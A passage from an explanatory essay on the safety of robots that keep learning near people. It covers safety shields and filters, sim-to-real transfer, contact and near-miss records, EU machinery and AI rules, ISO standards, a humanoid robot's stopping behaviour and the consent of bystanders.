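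A shield that predicted each new patient's blood sugar recovered much of this loss for most algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse, because one correction overshot and triggered the opposite correction. If a robot's shield has only one response to danger, engineers should test whether that response also suits the next person.

### From the simulator to the real robot

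A policy can also meet its cost limit in simulation and exceed it on hardware. A common precaution is domain randomization, which means training in many simulated worlds with different friction, mass and other physical properties. Constrained learning then limits the average cost across these worlds. If the cost is 10 in half of them and 40 in the other half, the average meets a limit of 25, but a real robot that resembles the second half would exceed that limit by 15.

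As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested domain randomization on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. On both robots, the policies met the cost limit in simulation and broke it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR instead adds a penalty wherever the simulated worlds disagree:

training cost = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

where c is the ordinary cost of action a in state s, v measures how much the worlds' predictions of the next state vary, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both real robots. The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real gap. Nobody can measure that gap before the robot runs, and if every simulated world omits a person who reaches across the table, they will all agree and the penalty will be small.

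Each software update raises the same problem again. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) simulated a series of updates in three environments, with 20 training runs in each. Constrained policy optimization earned the most reward but frequently put policies into use that exceeded the cost limit. The paper's own method, Dejavu, which tests candidate policies, stayed within its safety requirement in every environment. These tests may need more data when the gap between simulation and reality is larger, so a robot that gets a new policy every minute may never collect enough.

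A new tool can change the risk even if the policy stays the same. At 0.25 m/s, the arm at the shared table stays within the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand but exceeds the limit for a sharp corner. A clean record with a blunt gripper therefore would not show whether the arm is safe with a sharp-cornered tool.

### Switching off the shield

A policy can have no accidents in training and still depend completely on a safety filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while a filter corrected any command that might cause a collision. When they removed the filter from a policy trained with a standard learning algorithm, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

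This dependence has two causes. First, the misplaced credit described earlier makes unsafe commands look as good as safe ones. Second, the filter keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

Gadipudi and colleagues address both problems. They train the policy on the corrected movements instead of the original commands. They also generate situations in which robots are about to collide and train the policy to copy the filter's output, so no robot has to enter these situations during training. When the policy ran without the filter, the first change alone reduced collisions to 8% of episodes, and both together reduced them to zero.

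Their theory explains how closely the policy has to copy the filter. If it never breaks the filter's condition by more than ν, the robots cross their safety margin by at most

ν/α

where α controls how quickly the filter lets them approach the margin. With ν at 0.1 m/s and α at 2 per second, they intrude by at most 5 cm, so a 10 cm margin would prevent a collision. This holds for idealized robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with inertia, an extra error can use up most of the margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

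Policies that sensed only their surroundings ran without the filter for 1,800 simulated episodes across six settings and had no collisions. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one in 600. With 200 attempts a shift at the shared table, that would be one collision every three shifts. In a harder test with 16 robots, the same kind of policy collided in 7% of episodes. On real Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

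There is a good argument for leaving the shield, or safety filter, on instead. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that a learner may come to depend on its filter, but that this is harmless if the filter stays on in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a filter can converge to the best policy that respects the safety rule, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the robot as little as possible.

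Keeping the shield is clearly the better choice for a robot near people. Engineers should still test the policy without it, using padded dummies, because an unnoticed tracking error can disable the shield in much the same way as switching it off. If the camera system misplaces a hand by 30 cm, the shield may let through any action the policy selects.

A safety filter that prevents one kind of accident can make another more common. *ShieldNN* (2020) reports that a car trained with an obstacle filter hit the curb more often than one trained without it, in both training and testing. Counting only obstacle collisions would have made the filtered car look safer.

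Removing a human supervisor should raise similar concerns, but there is less evidence. The results of the takeover experiments described earlier do not include how often the robot touches someone when it runs the finished policy without a supervisor.

### Can simulated accidents make a robot safer?

If a shield can keep a robot from learning what is dangerous, a robot that has had thousands of simulated accidents might be safer than one that has had none. The basic case for this, from As and colleagues, is that simulation lets a robot learn from unsafe actions that would be catastrophic in reality. It can find out which movements lead to a collision and practise getting out of dangerous situations.

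The best direct evidence comes from a video game. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained programs to play two-player Snake, with and without a shield that blocked risky turns. When tested with the shield off, the program trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games and crashed less often than the programs trained with one, which won between 698 and 776. Penalizing the shielded learners for each blocked turn narrowed the gap but did not close it. With the shield on, all the programs won between 906 and 925 games.

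That comparison favours simulated accidents because the programs played the same game before and after training, so a crash in Snake showed them exactly what a later crash would be like. A simulated hand may move, bend and react differently from a real one.

Having accidents does not always teach a robot to avoid them, even in simulation. Thumm and Althoff's unshielded arm kept hitting the simulated person and never learned to move around them. In the whiteboard and sweeping experiments described earlier, full practice in simulation nearly tripled the unsafe events on the real robot.

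So a high count of simulated violations is no more reassuring than a low one. Safety in use depends on whether the simulator represents the danger accurately and whether the policy has learned to avoid it, which only a later test can show. The invented near-collisions of Gadipudi and colleagues seem more promising than raw accidents, because the filter supplies the right response and the learner doesn't have to find it. But engineers don't have a filter that can do this for a cup that shatters in the gripper.

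### A record that covers training and use

A paper would have to record the same events in training and in use to compare the two. The table shows an example of such a record for the arm at the shared table, with invented figures.

| Entry | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with someone within reach | 200 | 2,000 |
| Contacts below the force and pressure limits | 6 | 20 |
| Contacts above a limit, without injury | 0 | 1 |
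| Injuries | 0 | 0 |
| Near misses | 30 | 100 |
| Shield interventions | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Supervisor takeovers to protect someone | 90 | No supervisor |
| Protection | Shield, supervisor, 0.25 m/s limit | Shield, 0.5 m/s limit |
| Policy updates | Every minute | Every week |

The arm looks safer in use than in training, since light contacts fell from 3 to 1 per 100 hours and near misses from 15 to 5. But the one hard contact happened in use, after the speed limit had doubled. The lack of hard contacts in training is weak evidence of safety, because an arm that averages one per 2,000 hours would still go 200 hours without one about 90% of the time.

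The supervisor's 90 takeovers may also have kept the number of contacts low. If only a tenth of them prevented a contact, the arm would have touched someone 15 times in training without the supervisor, instead of 6. A paper that left out the supervisor would make the policy seem safer than it was.

Researchers would need to settle their definitions before training starts. They could define a near miss as any moment when the arm passes within 5 cm of someone, fast enough that a collision would exceed the contact limits. Each entry would also need the details described earlier, such as the speed of a contact, the reason for a takeover and the policy version.

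Some of this is already normal practice. In their study of emergency stops, Thumm and colleagues plotted reward and shield interventions throughout training, with confidence intervals across several runs. Continuing these plots after the robot is installed would take little extra work.

Near misses are the most useful addition because they accumulate quickly. Thirty are enough to estimate their rate to within about a third, while a useful bound on the injury rate may take 250,000 hours. But nobody yet knows how many near misses a learning robot has for each injury, and the ratio probably changes with the robot's speed and tools. Measuring it would require counting both near misses and injuries for the same robots, in training and in use.

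## Do safety rules allow a robot to keep learning near people?

Manufacturers cannot wait for 250,000 hours of records before selling a robot, so safety rules rely mainly on assessing the machine before anyone uses it. Under European Union (EU) law, a robot may keep learning near people if its manufacturer planned for this and the learning cannot weaken its safety functions. It is hard to show that both conditions hold, because nobody knows what the robot will have learned a year later.

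### Approving a machine that stays the same

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. The manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the arm at the shared table, the intended use might be racking blunt cups at up to 0.25 m/s, and a foreseeable misuse might be leaning across the arm to reach a spoon. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and reduces the risks, first through safer design, then with guards and sensors, and finally with warnings to users.

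Many of these measures depend on a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone steps through a light curtain. Engineers grade safety functions by reliability. Performance level d, a common grade for robots, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For ordinary electronics, engineers can calculate the failure rate from those of the parts. They have no such rates for a neural network, so they would have to test it. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or nearly 16 years for 96 robots working 2,000 hours a year. They would have to start the test again whenever the network changed.

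Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but some categories need a check by an independent body. Both kinds of assessment describe the machine at one moment. The SELFI robot received a new policy about once a minute, so it would have gone through roughly 120 versions in two hours of learning.

The usual answer is to certify a fixed safety layer and leave the learned policy uncertified. At the shared table, the manufacturer would certify the speed limit, the shield and the emergency stop, and assume that the policy might command anything. The safety case then still holds when the policy changes. Thumm and Althoff's proof uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, because the layer protects people only from the harms its rules cover.

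### What the EU rules allow

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It contains several rules for machines that learn:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a "learning phase".
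- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The arm could therefore learn a quicker way to rack cups, but it could not start sorting cutlery unless the manufacturer had planned for it. The first rule is the hardest to satisfy. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, raised the concern that manufacturers may be unable to fully assess machine-learning risks before a product goes on sale.

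An unplanned change may count as a "substantial modification", in which case whoever made it must assess the machine again. To count, the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and the remedy must involve either new protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. If the arm learns to swing over the chair where someone sits, and engineers can fix this by retraining it, the movement is dangerous but probably would not count as a substantial modification.

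The record-keeping rules are also narrower than an accident investigator would want. Manufacturers must enable a log of safety software versions that goes back five years, and the robot's data on safety-related decisions must be kept for one year. Authorities can request these records to check that the machine complies. An investigator could therefore find out which version of the shield was running, but not necessarily which policy. (A separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of software modifications, which may cover policy updates, but it sets no period for keeping that evidence.)

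Designers must also minimise operators' fatigue and stress, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work rate set by the machine. A person who watches a learning arm for 131 minutes and steers it for 24 seconds is doing that kind of monitoring. Someone who has to sort cutlery faster because the arm has sped up is working at a rate set by the machine.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

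The EU rules are strictest when machine learning performs the safety function itself. An independent body must assess any safety component or built-in safety system that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The preamble to the adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) justifies this on the grounds that such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data could make harm more likely and more severe.

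The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers networks whose parameters no longer change after training, because their behaviour still came from learning and can be hard to predict. The preamble gives some support to a narrower reading, since it exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense, so it meets only the first condition.

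Intertek's reading is safer for people near the robot, because a camera network that fails to detect a hand is dangerous whether or not it is still learning. However, Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and would benefit from a broad rule. The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" also suggests a system that is still changing. Official guidance could settle the matter, but it is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of its guide on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

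The table applies the rules to the shared table. An "own assessment" is one that the manufacturer carries out.

| Part of the system | Performs a safety function? | Likely route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that learns to rack cups | No | Own assessment |
| Shield with fixed, hand-written rules | Yes | Own assessment if it follows a suitable official standard, otherwise an independent body |
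| Frozen camera network that finds hands for the shield | Yes | Independent body on Intertek's reading, unclear otherwise |
| Camera network that keeps learning at work | Yes | Independent body |

This gives manufacturers a strong reason not to use learning in the safety layer. That makes sense for an arm with a simple shield, but it could discourage them from using a learned camera system that detects hands better than a conventional sensor.

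### The AI Act after July 2026

Machinery with AI safety functions was also due to come under the detailed requirements of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

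EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full from January 2027. But the extra protection will arrive later than under the original timetable, which would have applied all of the AI Act's rules by 2 August 2027.

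The new requirements will cover few robots at first. The UK government has examined them because the Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects relatively few machines to contain AI that counts as high-risk. AI in a machine counts only if it is a safety component, which includes a part whose failure could endanger people, and the machine belongs to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides independent assessment.

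The policy at the shared table could meet the first condition, since a bad command could injure someone. It would probably fail the second, because ordinary robot arms are not on the list. Serious incidents would therefore go unreported for many of the learning robots for which accident records are most needed. The argument for the narrow scope is that small manufacturers would otherwise pay for extra checks on features unrelated to safety. This is a good reason to exempt a program that saves electricity, but a weak one to exempt a policy that moves a heavy arm.

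### ISO standards in late 2026

Standards are voluntary under EU law, but a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. ISO has published new standards for industrial robots, but its new standards for service robots and balancing robots are still drafts.

| Standard | What it covers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
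| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft, in the approval phase in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The new ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. It adds explicit requirements for safety functions. The service robot standard has also been slow to change, and the 2014 edition remains in place until ISO publishes the new one. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025.

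Work on the balancing standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. The standard will apply only in industrial environments, which another ISO draft defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shopping centre. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards do not address dynamic stability or contact with untrained users.

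### A robot that cannot simply switch off

In September 2026, the US company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot it designed to work close to people. Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people, then avoids them, stops or sits down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

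Sitting down matters because a standing humanoid falls if its motors lose power. If a 32 kg robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 157 J, hundreds of times the energy limit for a blunt blow to the hand. Only part of that energy would reach a person, but a small part would be enough to injure them. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a stop on an earlier Digit that kept the motors powered while the robot slowed and then cut the power. Cutting power to a two-legged robot is safe only if the robot has first reached a position from which it cannot fall far.

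The Machinery Regulation can allow a robot to keep learning near people. A normal stop must end with the power off, but a machine may keep its motors powered during an operational stop if it keeps checking that it is stationary. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger a protective movement such as sitting down.

However, sitting down takes time. If the robot needs half a second to detect someone and two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 m before it is seated. Someone may come round a corner much closer than that, and the robot would then have to stay balanced and keep still, or move away.

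Balancing also makes it harder to separate the certified layer from the learned policy. Brakes can stop an arm whatever task it is doing. A humanoid has to balance until it is seated, so if its balance controller is learned, that controller becomes part of the safety function. Digit's controller learns in simulation, which NVIDIA, its chip supplier, presents as a way to avoid trial and error on the warehouse floor. This avoids changing the policy while the robot works near people, but leaves open how to certify a frozen policy. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, when the new rules begin to apply.

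The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if nobody was injured in that time, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above about 9 injuries per 200,000 hours. Those hours are also weak evidence that a robot is safe without barriers, since the earlier models had to work behind them.

There is still a reasonable case for letting such robots work without walls around them. Agility's chief business officer argues that a warehouse cannot wall off each of 150 robots, and a standard written without experience of shared workspaces could easily regulate the wrong dangers. But Claims Journal also notes that legged robots are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots. For jobs on a flat floor, a wheeled base would avoid much of the problem.

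### People who never agreed to take part

Approval rules concern whether a machine is safe enough, while research ethics also concerns whether the people exposed to it agreed to be. In a university study, volunteers normally learn about the risks beforehand and can leave at any time. The people who rated SELFI had volunteered, but most of those who walked past while it was learning had not.

Berkeley's ethics committee did not count the project as human-subjects research. The US federal definition depends on whether researchers obtain information about people, for example by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, not on whether a machine might hit them. Research in which a robot approaches passers-by to record their reactions seems at least close to meeting that definition. The federal rules also apply mainly to research that the government funds or conducts, so a company whose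 robots learn in a customer's warehouse may not need an ethics review.

Hirose and colleagues wanted to record natural behaviour, which is a good scientific reason not to ask everyone first. That may justify a slight risk to passers-by from a small, slow robot with a bumper, but it would not justify the same approach with an arm that can break a finger.

Co-workers can't avoid a robot as easily as passers-by, who can usually take another corridor. A worker may fear losing their job if they refuse to sit beside a robot arm that is still learning, so their agreement means little unless they can move to other work without losing pay. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that ethical and social questions received less attention than physical safety.

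Spectators get even less protection from the EU's rules. A robot that does not comply with the Machinery Regulation may still appear at a trade fair or demonstration if the organisers protect people and a sign states that it does not comply. The regulation's preamble justifies this by stating that such a display "would not present any safety risk", which is hard to accept after humanoids have kicked children at shows in China. The sign is meant to tell potential buyers that the robot is not yet for sale, so it does not have to warn parents to keep their children back.

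Even without asking every passer-by to sign a form, researchers could post a notice that a robot is learning, keep another route open, and let an outside reviewer stop the trial after a set number of contacts. Co-workers would also need to hear about important changes, since agreeing to sit beside an arm moving at 0.25 m/s does not mean agreeing to 0.5 m/s.
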